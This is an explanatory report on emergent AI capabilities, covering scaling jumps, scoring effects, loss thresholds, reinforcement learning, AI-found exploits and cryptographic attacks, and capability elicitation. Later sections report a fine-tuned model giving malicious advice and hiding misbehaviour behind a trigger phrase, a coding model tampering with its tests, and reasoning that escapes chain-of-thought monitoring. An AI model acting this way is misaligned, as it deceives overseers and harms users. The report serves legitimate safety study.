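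Results on single tasks can be much less regular. Ganguli and colleagues give the example of three-digit addition. Versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion weights got less than 1% of the sums right. The version with 13 billion weights got 8% right, and the one with 175 billion got 80%.

### Wei and colleagues' definition

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an emergent ability as one that is "not present in smaller models but is present in larger models", and adds that such an ability cannot be predicted just by extrapolating the smaller models' results. Risk assessors use the word "emergent" more broadly, for any unplanned capability.

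Word in Context tests whether a model can tell if a word such as "bank" means the same thing in two sentences. Guessing scores 50%, and GPT-3 and DeepMind's Chinchilla did no better, even at their largest sizes. GPT-3's developers had suggested that its design might be to blame. But Google's PaLM had much the same basic design, and its largest version, which took several times as much computation to train as Chinchilla, scored clearly above 50%. Extrapolating from the GPT-3 and Chinchilla scores would have led to the wrong conclusion that scale did not help.

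Better training can make an ability appear at a smaller model size. Steele and Katz (2026), in *Scaling Trends for Multi-Hop Contextual Reasoning in Mid-Scale Language Models*, asked models to work out an invented password from clues, such as a relative's name and her year of birth, in different parts of a set of documents. LLaMA-3, with 8 billion weights, solved five of 15 problems, while the older LLaMA-2, with 13 billion, solved one.

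Finding a threshold also requires results from many models. Steele and Katz fitted an S-shaped curve to their own results and those of one larger model from earlier research, and estimated a threshold of about 50 billion weights. They call this figure highly speculative because none of their own models used more than about 13 billion weights at a time.

### How all-or-nothing scoring can create a jump

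Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argue in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of these jumps come from how researchers score the answers. Suppose a task has ten steps and a model gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others. Its chance of getting the whole task right is p¹⁰, the same kind of calculation as for the Tower of Hanoi.

| Chance of getting each step right | Average number of steps right | Chance of getting all ten right |
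|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 0.1% |
| 80% | 8 | 11% |
| 90% | 9 | 35% |
| 95% | 9.5 | 60% |
| 99% | 9.9 | 90% |

If these were five successive models, a tester who counted correct steps would see fairly steady progress, while one who gave credit only for perfect answers would see almost no success from the first model and then a steep climb. Raising p from 50% to 51% adds 0.02 percentage points to the chance of complete success, but raising it from 95% to 96% adds 6.6 points.

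Small tests make the jump look even sharper. The first model succeeds about once in 1,000 attempts, so it has a 91% chance of scoring zero on a test of 100 questions. The tester would probably report that the ability was absent. The tester would need about 3,100 questions to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one success.

Multiple-choice tests can have a similar effect. A model gets the mark only if it gives the right answer a higher probability than any other, so its score does not change if that probability rises from 10% to 30% while a wrong answer stays at 40%. In 2024 Schaeffer and other colleagues found that this dependence on the wrong answers makes scores hard to predict, because the probabilities of wrong answers change less regularly with scale than the probability of the right one.

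The 2023 paper tested the argument in three ways. First, the researchers had models from the GPT-3 family multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit ones. Accuracy rose sharply with size when only perfect answers counted, but smoothly when the score reflected how far each answer was from the correct one. A larger set of test questions showed that even the smaller models did better than chance. Second, the researchers examined BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tasks, and found that over 92% of its reported emergent abilities appeared under two scoring rules, one for multiple choice and one that required an exact match. Third, they made image-processing networks seem to gain abilities suddenly by choosing a strict enough scoring rule.

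This is strong evidence that scoring causes many of the reported jumps. It does not show that scoring causes all of them, because the argument assumes that the chance of getting each step right improves smoothly.

### When only complete success matters

For many harms, the all-or-nothing score is the relevant one, even when the underlying skill improves gradually. An intruder who gets past nine of ten defences may still steal nothing. If a new model raises the success rate against each of the ten from 80% to 95%, the chance of a complete break-in rises from 11% to 60%.

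A graded score would still have helped the defenders, since they could have seen the 80% and prepared. But evaluators have to know the steps before they can score them. Experts who build a cyber range can list the stages of a likely attack, but nobody has such a list for a method that a model has yet to invent.

A jump can also come from a second skill, such as retrying failed steps. With one independent retry per step, the model with an 80% success rate per step would have a 66% chance of finishing all ten steps, up from 11%. A tester who measured only first attempts would see no improvement.

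Some harms don't require complete success. An intruder who gets halfway may already have copied the staff's passwords. An assessor therefore needs scores for both complete success and partial progress, and has to decide which matters more for the harm in question.

### Abilities that depend on a level of loss

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) compared models by their loss after pretraining, the first stage of training, which uses large amounts of text, rather than by size. They trained models with 1.5 billion, 6 billion and 32 billion weights and tested them at many points during training. A small model can reach the same loss as a larger one if it trains for longer. Models with the same loss did about equally well on the tests, whatever their size.

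On some tests, such as MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects), all three models did no better than guessing until their loss fell to about 2.2, and then they improved. The pattern remained when the researchers used graded scores, such as the probability a model assigned to the right answer, so all-or-nothing scoring cannot fully explain these thresholds.

The figure of 2.2 applies only to the text and tokens that Du and colleagues used. Another company's model could have a much lower loss simply because its test text was more predictable, so nobody can apply the threshold to a different model family.

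A smooth overall loss can also hide sudden changes in its parts. *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training* tracked the loss on a million tokens of unseen text across five training runs, and found that the loss on individual tokens often rose or fell suddenly. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) suggests a reason. It proposes that a model learns a very large number of small, separate skills, starting with the ones it can use most often. The model may learn each skill abruptly, but the loss averaged over thousands of skills falls smoothly. If the theory is right, total loss could be perfectly predictable and still not show when a model will learn a particular skill.

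### Identical training runs that end differently

A network starts training with random weights and usually sees its examples in a random order. A number called the seed determines both. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small networks many times, changing only the seed. One task was to add numbers longer than any in the training examples.

On tasks like this, the results could split between runs that learned a method that worked on the longer numbers and runs that failed almost completely. A run's chance of success changed gradually with network size. A researcher who trained only one network of each size could still see a sudden jump, at a size that depended partly on luck.

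This matters because a company rarely trains the same large model twice. Suppose a training method produces a dangerous ability in 10% of runs at a certain size. Even if the company tried five runs, there would be a 59% chance that none had the ability. It could then conclude that the method was safe at that size and find the ability in the sixth run.

Most of this evidence comes from small networks and artificial tasks, although Zhao and colleagues also found differences of this kind in language models' MMLU scores. Some sudden changes also don't seem to be a matter of luck, since those in *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training* were surprisingly consistent across its five runs. Only repeated training could show which pattern a particular dangerous ability follows, and repeatedly training the largest models would be extremely expensive.

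### Abrupt changes inside networks

Some networks reorganise quickly during training. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic, 2022) describes one case, involving induction heads. An induction head is a small part of a language model that continues a pattern from earlier in the text. If "Ingrid Vance" appears on the first page and "Ingrid" appears on the third, the head locates what followed "Ingrid" the first time and raises the score of "Vance" as the next word.

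In models with at least two attention layers, these heads formed during a short period early in training. The loss curve had a visible bump at that point, and the models quickly became much better at using earlier text to predict later text. When the researchers switched the heads off in small models, most of this ability disappeared. For large models, the only evidence that the heads caused the improvement was that both appeared at the same time, which is weaker evidence.

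Another example is grokking, which Power, Burda and colleagues at OpenAI reported in 2022. They trained small networks on "clock" arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around after reaching a limit, and held back some problems for testing. One network got nearly all its training problems right within 1,000 steps but needed close to a million to do as well on the test problems. For most of that time, it appeared from the test results to have only memorised the answers.

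Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) then worked out what was happening inside such a network, in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*. The network had learned to treat addition as rotation around a circle, much as adding hours moves the hand of a clock. It developed this method gradually, while its test score was still poor. The score rose sharply only near the end, as the network lost the memorised answers that had been interfering with the method.

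Grokking therefore partly supports both sides. The network really did change from memorising to calculating, and its test performance jumped, but a researcher who knew what to measure inside it could have seen the change coming. Nanda and colleagues found their measures only after taking apart a network that had already learned the method, and nobody has a comparable measure for an ability such as planning a cyberattack.

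Both examples also concern a single network during training, whereas Wei and colleagues compared finished models of different sizes. An internal transition could explain a jump between finished models if only the larger ones had gone through it, but researchers would have to show this for each ability.

### Whether reinforcement learning creates new abilities

Pretraining cannot account for all recent progress. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that pretraining loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. Yet GPT-5, released between the two, had a time horizon about 60 times as long as GPT-4's. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, reports that the reasoning model o3 scored 149 on a measure of capability and GPT-4o scored 127, although their pretraining losses were similar. Lorica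 credits much of the difference to reinforcement learning, in which a model tries problems and software rewards the attempts that succeed.

Researchers disagree about whether this second stage gives a model new abilities or only makes it more reliable at using abilities the base model (the model after pretraining) already had.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) argued for the second view in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* They gave models many attempts at each problem and counted it as solved if any attempt was right. If p is the chance of success on each try, the chance of at least one success in k tries is:

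1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A base model that solves a problem 2% of the time will probably seem unable to solve it if tested once, but it has a 99% chance of solving it at least once in 256 tries. In the study, the models trained with reinforcement learning solved more problems than the base models when each had a single try, but the base models solved more when both had enough tries. The researchers concluded that this training had made the models favor solutions they could already find, and had narrowed the range of problems they could solve.

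Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) objected that a base model can reach the right answer by bad reasoning, especially in mathematics problems where the answer is a single number. They used another model to check the reasoning and counted an attempt as a success only if both the reasoning and the answer were correct. By this measure, the model trained with reinforcement learning stayed ahead of the base model on some hard mathematics tests, even when both had many tries.

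Other experiments suggest that the length and content of the training matter. In *ProRL* (2025), Liu, Diao and colleagues at Nvidia trained a small model for much longer than usual and on a wider range of problems. It learned to solve some kinds of problem that the base model failed to solve however many attempts it was given. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) taught a model a set of simple operations on strings of letters, then used reinforcement learning to reward it for combining them. It learned to combine them in ways it had not practised, including in longer chains than any in its training. Ordinary training on correct examples did not have this effect.

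*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (Zhang, Neubig and Yue, 2025) offers a way to reconcile these results. In its controlled experiments, reinforcement learning produced real gains when the problems were just beyond what the model could already do and pretraining had included at least a little of the relevant material. It added little when the problems were easy or far out of reach.

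Evidence from 2026 shows how much models can improve after pretraining. Ivanov studied 19 open-weight reasoning models in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*. Among models with the same pretraining loss, scores on Epoch AI's combined index still rose by 6.9 points a year, about half the 13.3 points a year gained by the best open-weight models. This result is consistent with both views, so it doesn't show which is right. Raschka, for example, believes that pretraining supplies the knowledge and later training lets the model access it.

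The gains may also come in bursts and only in some areas. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* reports that progress on three of four measures sped up around the time reasoning models arrived. Progress did not speed up on the fourth, which allows only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests this may be because recent reinforcement learning has not focused on such conditions. The blogger nostalgebraist notes in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that OpenAI's progress on Epoch AI's index roughly doubled in speed in 2024, and Anthropic's in late 2025. He suggests that each company may have sped up when it adopted large-scale reinforcement learning.

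The dispute affects when assessors should test. If reinforcement learning only brings out existing abilities, testers could look for dangerous ones in the base model by giving it many attempts. If it creates new abilities, finding no dangerous ones in the base model would not show that the finished model was safe. Even on the first view, a rise in the success rate on a single try from 2% to 60% is a large practical change. An attacker who can easily check each attempt, such as by trying a password, might be able to use the base model, but an attacker with only one chance would need the finished model.

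### The faster fall in pretraining loss

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's record of pretraining loss in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), which argues that developers should use loss as a common measure of progress and as a basis for shared safety standards. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. These losses correspond to average probabilities (geometric means) of 37%, 40% and 47% for the correct next token, and the differences multiply over a long piece of text.

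METR fitted two connected straight lines to the data in Cotra and Denain (2026), *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. The data cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same unseen code from OpenAI. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. Under an ordinary scaling law, steady growth in computation would have gradually slowed the fall.

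This could matter under all-or-nothing scoring. When a model's loss falls by d, its chance of reproducing a typical n-token piece of code exactly grows by a factor of e^(nd). For a 20-token line, a year's progress multiplies that chance by about 1.6 at the old rate and about 23 at the new rate. Real tasks are less strict because many different lines of code may work, but small changes in loss can still lead to large changes in what a model completes.

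A faster fall in loss also leaves less time to react. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities when loss reaches 0.68 to 0.70. Falling from 0.76 to 0.70 would have taken 2.7 years at the old rate, but would take less than five months at the new one. If particular abilities do appear at particular levels of loss, a company could pass several of those levels between one model and the next, with no intermediate model to test.

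The figures do not show which abilities to expect. Mowshowitz quotes the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody on Earth had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. OpenAI noticed the connection between 0.76 and new mathematics afterwards, which is the pattern Ganguli and colleagues had described four years earlier.

The acceleration itself is uncertain for several reasons. Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI used only a small amount of test data, and that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the curve's shape may come from the measurement. After GPT-4, OpenAI changed how its models split text into tokens, which could affect the comparison. Recent models also train on more code, so a test on code might exaggerate their progress. Ivanov found some evidence against this in open-weight models, where measuring loss on code, web pages or other text made little difference.

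The acceleration may also be temporary. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of research at once. If so, loss should fall more slowly once the company has caught up. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, has since published Anthropic's loss curve, which also falls over time. A similar acceleration in other companies' curves would count against gw's explanation if those companies had not had the same trouble scaling up pretraining.

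Loss also captures only some of the capabilities that can surprise an assessor. As Kaplan points out, it does not depend on reinforcement learning, so the OpenAI curve was nearly flat during the years when reasoning models arrived. Loss can also make a model look weaker than it is. Ivanov gives the example of a model that never writes the letter Z. It could be extremely capable, but its loss would be infinite because it gives some correct tokens a probability of zero.

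### What each side would have to show

To make their case, people who think that scoring creates the jumps would have to choose a graded measure in advance, track it in smaller models, and use it to predict when a larger model will start to succeed completely. Finding a smooth measure after the jump is much weaker evidence, because researchers who try enough measures will probably find one that looks smooth. The predictions would also have to cover long tasks that matter to safety. For Zero Energy, this would require scoring how far GPT-5.6 Sol and earlier models got and showing that those scores predicted GPT-6 Astra's success.

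To show that a capability appears suddenly, researchers would have to find a jump that remains when they use a graded score, thousands of test questions, many closely spaced training checkpoints and several random seeds. The thresholds that Du and colleagues found do remain with a graded score. The evidence would be stronger if researchers could also identify a change inside the network and remove the ability by reversing it, as Olsson and colleagues did for induction heads in small models.

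To show that reinforcement learning creates an ability, researchers would have to demonstrate that the base model fails even with good prompts and a very large number of attempts, and that the trained model succeeds by sound reasoning. Researchers who think the base model already had the ability would have to get the same results from it at a cost a real user could afford.

Researchers will soon be able to test whether loss predicts particular abilities. If OpenAI's models keep improving at their recent rate, a model with a loss of 0.76 would have a successor at 0.68 in about six months. Anyone who believes that loss reliably predicts abilities could publish a list of what the successor will and will not be able to do before OpenAI trains it.

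## How intended capabilities are separated from emergent ones

A list of predictions published before training would show whether anyone had foreseen a new ability, but not whether the developers wanted it or trained the model for it. People use the word "emergent" for abilities that were unforeseen, unwanted or not trained for, and in other senses too. Wisakanto and colleagues apply it to unplanned capabilities and to behaviour that arises between a system and its surroundings or when several AI systems interact. Wei and colleagues use it for abilities that smaller models lack.

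An assessor can keep these meanings apart by asking four questions about a capability:

- Did the developers set out to build it?
- Did training teach or reward it?
- Did anyone predict it?
- Does it appear only when several parts or systems work together?

Whether developers wanted a capability, whether they trained for it, and whether they could have predicted it are separate questions, and the answers can differ for a single capability. Suppose a company wants its next model to read handwriting and finds that the model can already do so before any special training. Or suppose training rewards a coding model whenever its program passes a set of tests, and the model learns to tamper with the tests. Nobody wanted this skill, but training rewarded it, and an experienced developer might well have predicted it.

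Risk assessments usually call a capability emergent if developers did not train for it or did not predict it, so readers cannot tell from the label alone which applies.

### What counts as evidence

Each question calls for different evidence, and developers hold most of it.

| Question | Best evidence | What outsiders usually have |
|---|---|---|
| Did the developers set out to build it? | Specifications, product plans and tests chosen before training | Announcements and sales material |
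| Did training teach or reward it? | The training data, the list of rewarded tasks, and versions trained without them | A general description of the data |
| Did anyone predict it? | Dated forecasts with numbers | Public trend lines and a few published forecasts |
| Does it need a combination? | Tests of each part alone and of the whole | Tests of the finished product |

Design documents show which capabilities developers wanted, but a capability's absence from them is weak evidence that it was unintended, because no specification lists everything a general-purpose model might do. The tests a company prepared before training can reveal more, because a company that builds a test for hacking skill must at least have thought the skill might appear.

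Saying that a model was "trained for" a capability can mean that its training text discusses the subject, that its rewarded tasks require the skill itself, or that those tasks require a neighbouring skill that uses the same steps. For example, a model rewarded for repairing programs that crash has to learn to find the input that causes the crash, and many attacks start by finding such an input. The best evidence would come from training two versions of a model, one with the material suspected of producing the ability and one without it. This is very expensive for the largest models, and a cheaper small model might lack the ability either way.

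A forecast is most useful if it has a date and a number. According to Epoch AI, the best reasoning models have gained about 14 points a year on the organization's combined index since September 2024. A model released six months after the previous leader should therefore score about seven points higher, and a gain of 20 would be a surprise. But a model could match this trend and still improve sharply in one skill, because the index combines many skills.

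Comparing successive versions of a model on the same tests shows when a capability appeared, and the developer's record of what changed between versions may suggest why. The model's size, data and rewards usually all change together, so the comparison narrows down the cause without identifying it.

To find out whether a capability depends on a combination of parts, testers have to test the parts separately. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how several copies of one model worked together on an attack against HAWK, a proposed method for signing digital messages. One copy rejected the key idea as infeasible. Another found a way to use it, and the two exchanged messages until they agreed that the attack worked. A single copy with the same total amount of computation might have returned to the idea later, so only a test of that single copy could show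 whether the team was necessary.

### The cyber skill of Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not make it generally available, largely because of its skill at hacking. The model could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the safety document for the model, calls this a "striking leap" over earlier models.

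Anthropic wrote in its technical post on the model's cyber skills that it had not explicitly trained the model to have them, and that they had emerged as "a downstream consequence of general improvements in code, reasoning, and autonomy". The improvements that made the model better at repairing flaws also made it better at exploiting them.

The word "explicitly" in Anthropic's statement leaves room for some security-related tasks among the many used to teach the model coding. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, makes the stronger claim that Anthropic didn't train the model on such tasks at all. The model must also have read about hacking, because the system card says its training data included material from the public internet, which contains many descriptions of software flaws and attacks. Without a list of the rewarded tasks, an outsider can't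 tell how close they came to hacking.

The order of events modestly supports Anthropic's account. Early signs during training suggested that the model would have very strong general capabilities. This worried the company enough that, for the first time, it held a 24-hour safety review before allowing widespread internal use of an early version, which began on 24 February. Testing then revealed the leap in cyber skill. Anthropic (2026) also said that it had formed Project Glasswing, which gives organisations access to the model for defensive work, because of capabilities it had "observed". However, a company that had trained a model to hack and been surprised by how well it worked could describe the same sequence.

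The evidence on prediction is better, and shows that people had foreseen the kind of skill but not its level. AISI had tracked the cyber capabilities of AI models since 2023, starting with simple question-and-answer tests and making its evaluations harder as models improved. It described Mythos Preview as a step up in a field where performance "was already rapidly improving". Two years earlier, the best models could barely complete beginner-level tasks.

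The size of the step depends on the test. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) compared Mythos Preview with other models on three benchmarks. An exploit is a program or input that turns a software flaw into a working attack.

- ExploitBench uses 41 flaws, since repaired, in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. Mythos Preview gained the highest level of control on 21 of them. With the same scaffold, no other model did so on even one.
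- ExploitGym uses 898 repaired flaws from a wider range of software. With two hours per task, Mythos Preview exploited the intended flaw in 157 cases, and Claude Opus 4.6, released two months before it, in 15.
- SCONE-bench measures how much simulated money a model can steal from smart contracts, which are programs that hold and transfer cryptocurrency. Mythos Preview took $35 million, about 75% more than the next-best model.

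The skill seems to appear suddenly on ExploitBench, but on SCONE-bench it seems to continue a steep trend. All-or-nothing scoring explains part of the difference. ExploitBench also records 16 intermediate steps, and models from Opus 4.6 onward had begun to make progress on these without reaching the top level. Growth on SCONE-bench had also sped up, with stolen revenue doubling every 1.1 months in models before Opus 4.5 and every 0.7 months since. A forecast based on the older trend would have predicted growth of about 3.5 times in two months, while the newer rate gives about seven times. These rates are rough because SCONE-bench now contains only 12 contracts.

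Nobody could have precisely forecast how Mythos Preview would perform on ExploitBench or ExploitGym, because both appeared after the model was announced. Cheng and colleagues say that no public exploit benchmark was hard enough for the model when Anthropic released it.

The ExploitBench results also suggest that the skill did not require a special combination of model and scaffold. Mythos Preview gained full control of V8 on 21 of the 41 flaws using the standard scaffold. The only other model to gain full control did so on two, using its developer's private scaffold, so most of the difference was probably due to the model. Mythos Preview still needed some scaffold to run an attack at all.

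### From mathematics to cryptography

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography. A lattice is a regular grid of points, in this case with hundreds of dimensions. Some problems about these grids seem very hard even for a quantum computer, so governments have chosen lattice-based encryption to replace current methods, which a large quantum computer could break. The most efficient lattice-based methods use "structured" lattices, whose extra symmetry keeps the keys small but may also help an attacker.

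One of the papers gives a new quantum attack on some structured lattices. Its running time grows roughly as

n^(c · log n)

where n measures the size of each structured piece and c is a constant. With a base-2 logarithm and c set to 1 for illustration, the attack takes 2⁶⁴ steps when n is 256 and 2⁸¹ when n is 512, about 131,000 times as many. If an attack took 2ⁿ steps instead, the same doubling of n would multiply the work by 2²⁵⁶, a number with 78 digits. Against the new attack, larger structured pieces therefore add much less security than cryptographers had believed.

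The attack does not threaten encryption in use today. The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of 21 cryptographers, examined the results before publication. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) finds that breaking even the weakest versions of the US standards would actually take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations. Older attacks need far fewer operations, and even those are far out of reach. The standards also keep n fixed at 256 and gain strength by adding more pieces, so the attack's main advantage hardly applies to them. However, CIRG expects the attack to improve. The other papers helped defenders by strengthening the case for unstructured lattices.

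*Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* (Otto, 2026) reports that Anthropic produced these cryptography results with unreleased Claude models as part of its effort to test what its systems can do. A capability that people find by deliberately searching for it is still emergent if they did not train the model for it.

The evidence that general mathematical ability was responsible comes from earlier in the year. In July, Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview had found a much faster attack on HAWK, which had survived two years of expert review. For the smallest version, the attack cut the estimated work from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. The model spent about 60 hours reading the literature, reasoning mathematically and running experiments, at a cost of roughly $100,000. These are the general methods of research mathematics, and AI models had recently used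 them to solve well-known open problems. The researcher who supervised the model had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert on lattices, so they can have supplied little of the specialist knowledge.

In July, Anthropic wrote that the abilities behind the mathematical results also applied to cryptography and "may soon have more practical consequences". Because this warning came four months before the lattice papers, it counts as a prediction of the field where discoveries would occur, though not of any particular discovery, which is harder to foresee. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) describes how a staff member asked an unreleased model to attempt the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about the zeros of a certain function. The model did not prove it but "unexpectedly made strides" on a related problem, raising the proven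 minimum share of zeros that satisfy the hypothesis from 41.6% to 67.2%.

In the lattice case, outsiders most lack a record of the search. One success in five attempts suggests a much stronger capability than one in 5,000, and a system that withstood a long attack deserves more trust than one that nobody tried to break. CIRG therefore asks AI companies to share what they tried, which systems withstood attack and how much effort went into each.

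Companies may have good reasons to refuse. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced on 5 December that each had found weaknesses, separate from the lattice results, in cryptography that protects the internet, again while testing unreleased models. The companies reported the weaknesses to the US government but are withholding their methods and the exact dates they made the discoveries. This secrecy keeps the methods from attackers, but it also prevents outside researchers from comparing the dates with model versions to see when the capability emerged.

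General progress can also bring an ability that makes models harder to oversee. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026), Wang and colleagues found that the ability to reason without writing out the steps closely tracks improvements in pretraining, so it may grow even if no developer aims for it.

### "Intended purpose" in EU law

The EU's AI Act defines the "intended purpose" of an AI system as the use its provider intends, including the context and conditions of use, as described in the provider's instructions, sales material and technical documents. Whether the Act treats a system as high-risk depends largely on this purpose. For instance, a program sold for ranking job applicants is high-risk, and its provider must consider both the intended use and any reasonably foreseeable misuse.

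This works for a product with one job. The provider of the ranking program knows roughly who will use it and on whom, and can test it under those conditions. General-purpose models have no single job, and the Act defines them partly by their ability to perform a wide range of distinct tasks competently. A provider could truthfully state that its model helps with writing, analysis and programming, but an assessor would learn nothing about browser exploits or lattices. A narrower statement would not help much either, because declaring that a model is only for customer service limits what the provider promises without changing what the model can do.

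A developer can also assign a purpose to a capability after it emerges. Anthropic says it never explicitly trained Mythos Preview for cybersecurity, but it gave partner organisations access to the model only for cybersecurity work. Someone who read only the terms of access would conclude that Anthropic had designed the model for that work.

The Act deals with this problem partly by placing the legal duties of a provider on a company that gives a general-purpose system a high-risk purpose. For the most advanced models, it also regulates "systemic risk", which it ties to what a model can do rather than what its provider says it is for. Providers of these models must still keep technical documents that list, among other things, the tasks the model is intended to perform. An assessor with access to that list can compare it with test results to find unlisted skills, for which the provider may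 have planned no safeguards.

### Emergent misalignment is a change in propensity

In one well-known use, "emergent" refers to a behavior rather than a capability. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding examples in which an assistant inserted security flaws without telling the user. The resulting model also behaved badly on questions unrelated to code, for example by giving malicious advice and saying that AI should enslave humans. On eight selected questions, it gave such answers about 20% of the time, while the original model never did.

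The result was emergent in that nobody had aimed for it and the training examples did not contain it. But the original GPT-4o could have written the same sentences if asked to play a villain in a story, so a test of whether the model could produce them would have had the same outcome before and after the training. The training changed how often the model produced them unprompted, which is a propensity.

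In a control experiment, the researchers trained another copy of the model on the same flawed code, but changed the requests so that the user asked for insecure code for a computer security class. This copy also learned to write insecure code but did not become broadly misaligned, so practising the same skill had left the two copies with different tendencies. In a third version, the flawed code appeared only when the request contained a trigger phrase. The model's bad answers then appeared almost only with that phrase, so a tester who didn't know it would have missed most of them.

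Romero-Alvarado and colleagues note that capability and propensity can still raise risk together. Mythos Preview is an example. Anthropic considered it the best-aligned model it had trained, by essentially every available measure, but warned that its rare misaligned actions could be very concerning because it was so capable.

### Whether intended capabilities are safer

Capabilities that developers intend can still be harmful. A face recognition system that identifies peaceful protesters, for example, is working as designed. Many intended capabilities are dual-use, meaning that the same skill can be used for both helpful and harmful ends.

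Anthropic calls Mythos Preview's cyber skill "inherently dual-use". Later in 2026, it let security teams apply for one of three levels of access to its most capable models, including a successor, Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic was now deliberately offering customers a skill that had first appeared as a by-product of training. This suggests that the skill's origin has little effect on its danger, since an attacker who obtained the model could do the same damage whether or not the skill was intended.

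The main argument for dropping the distinction between intended and emergent capabilities from risk assessment is that neither the likelihood nor the severity of a harm depends on what the developer intended. The label also goes out of date, because a skill that surprises everyone in one model is expected in the next. Outsiders usually cannot verify the label either, and developers have reasons to misuse it. A developer that wants to avoid blame has a reason to call a dangerous skill emergent, while one that wants to seem in control has a reason to call it intended. An assessor who gave either label a lower risk rating would be rewarding developers for a convincing account of where the skill came from.

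The argument for keeping the distinction is that an intended capability usually comes with a specification, a set of tests and a team that has thought about misuse, while an unplanned one may have none of these. In two cases, the capability was ahead of the precautions. Public tests of exploit-building were too easy for Mythos Preview when it appeared. After their cryptographic discoveries, Anthropic and OpenAI said they were strengthening safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

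The origin of a skill also affects which remedies can work. If a model learned to hack mainly from a collection of attack programs, its developer could retrain it without them. If the skill came from general progress in coding and reasoning, as Anthropic believes, removing those programs would achieve much less, and the developer would have to rely on controlling access, filtering requests or warning defenders early. It would also have to repeat its cyber tests after every substantial improvement in general ability, even one made for unrelated reasons.

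It is better to leave the "intended" or "emergent" label out of the risk estimate and use the underlying evidence to plan testing. The lattice papers appeared four months after Anthropic's warning about mathematics and cryptography, which was enough time to prepare tests and consult specialists. An assessor can look for similar connections by asking which sensitive fields use the same steps as each skill a developer is rewarding. For a model learning to repair software, one such field is hacking. For a model learning to design proteins for medicines, the obvious field to check is toxin design, even if the developer's plans never mention it.

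## Finding and forecasting capabilities that ordinary tests miss

A protein-design model may have skill with toxins even if an assessor's tests find none. The model might have misread the prompt, lacked a tool it needed, run out of computing time, or succeeded too rarely for a success to appear in a small sample. As Wisakanto and colleagues note, test results are only lower bounds on capability. How close they come to the model's actual capability depends on how hard the testers tried.

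Elicitation is the effort to draw out a model's best performance, and the shortfall that remains is called the elicitation gap. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic research on AI capabilities, argues that a claim about what a model can do applies only to one test configuration unless it includes a description of how the testers elicited the performance.

*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between exhibiting a capability and possessing it. A model exhibits a capability if it does the task well with the prompt it is given. It possesses the capability if it would do so with some reasonable prompt, meaning one that does not supply the capability itself. For example, a reasonable prompt could ask a model to imitate a professional translator, but it could not include a French–English dictionary, which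 would supply part of the ability to translate.

### What each means of elicitation reveals and costs

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, made an early estimate of how much performance developers can add after the main training run. To compare very different techniques, they converted each improvement into training computation:

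compute-equivalent gain = C′/C

Here C is the computation used to train the model, and C′ is the computation needed to train a model that does equally well without the technique. If a model with a search engine matches an unaided model that took five times as much computation to train, the gain is 5. The table gives some of their estimates.

| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | Cost |
|---|---|---|
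| Putting a few solved examples in the prompt | Over 26 on one set of language tests, less on others | 5 to 50 times as much computation per answer |
| Asking the model to reason step by step | Over 9 on many benchmarks | 10 times as much per answer |
| Training the model to use a calculator, search engine and other tools | Over 20 on questions about facts, mathematics and dates | About 0.1% of the original training |
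| Running the model as an agent with memory and sub-tasks | Over 10 on a coding benchmark | About 80 times as much per answer |
| Generating 100 answers and having a second model choose one | Over 26 on a mathematics benchmark | About 0.05% of the original training, and 200 times as much per answer |
| Fine-tuning a small model on a larger model's explanations | About 10 on a range of benchmarks | About 2.5% of the original training |

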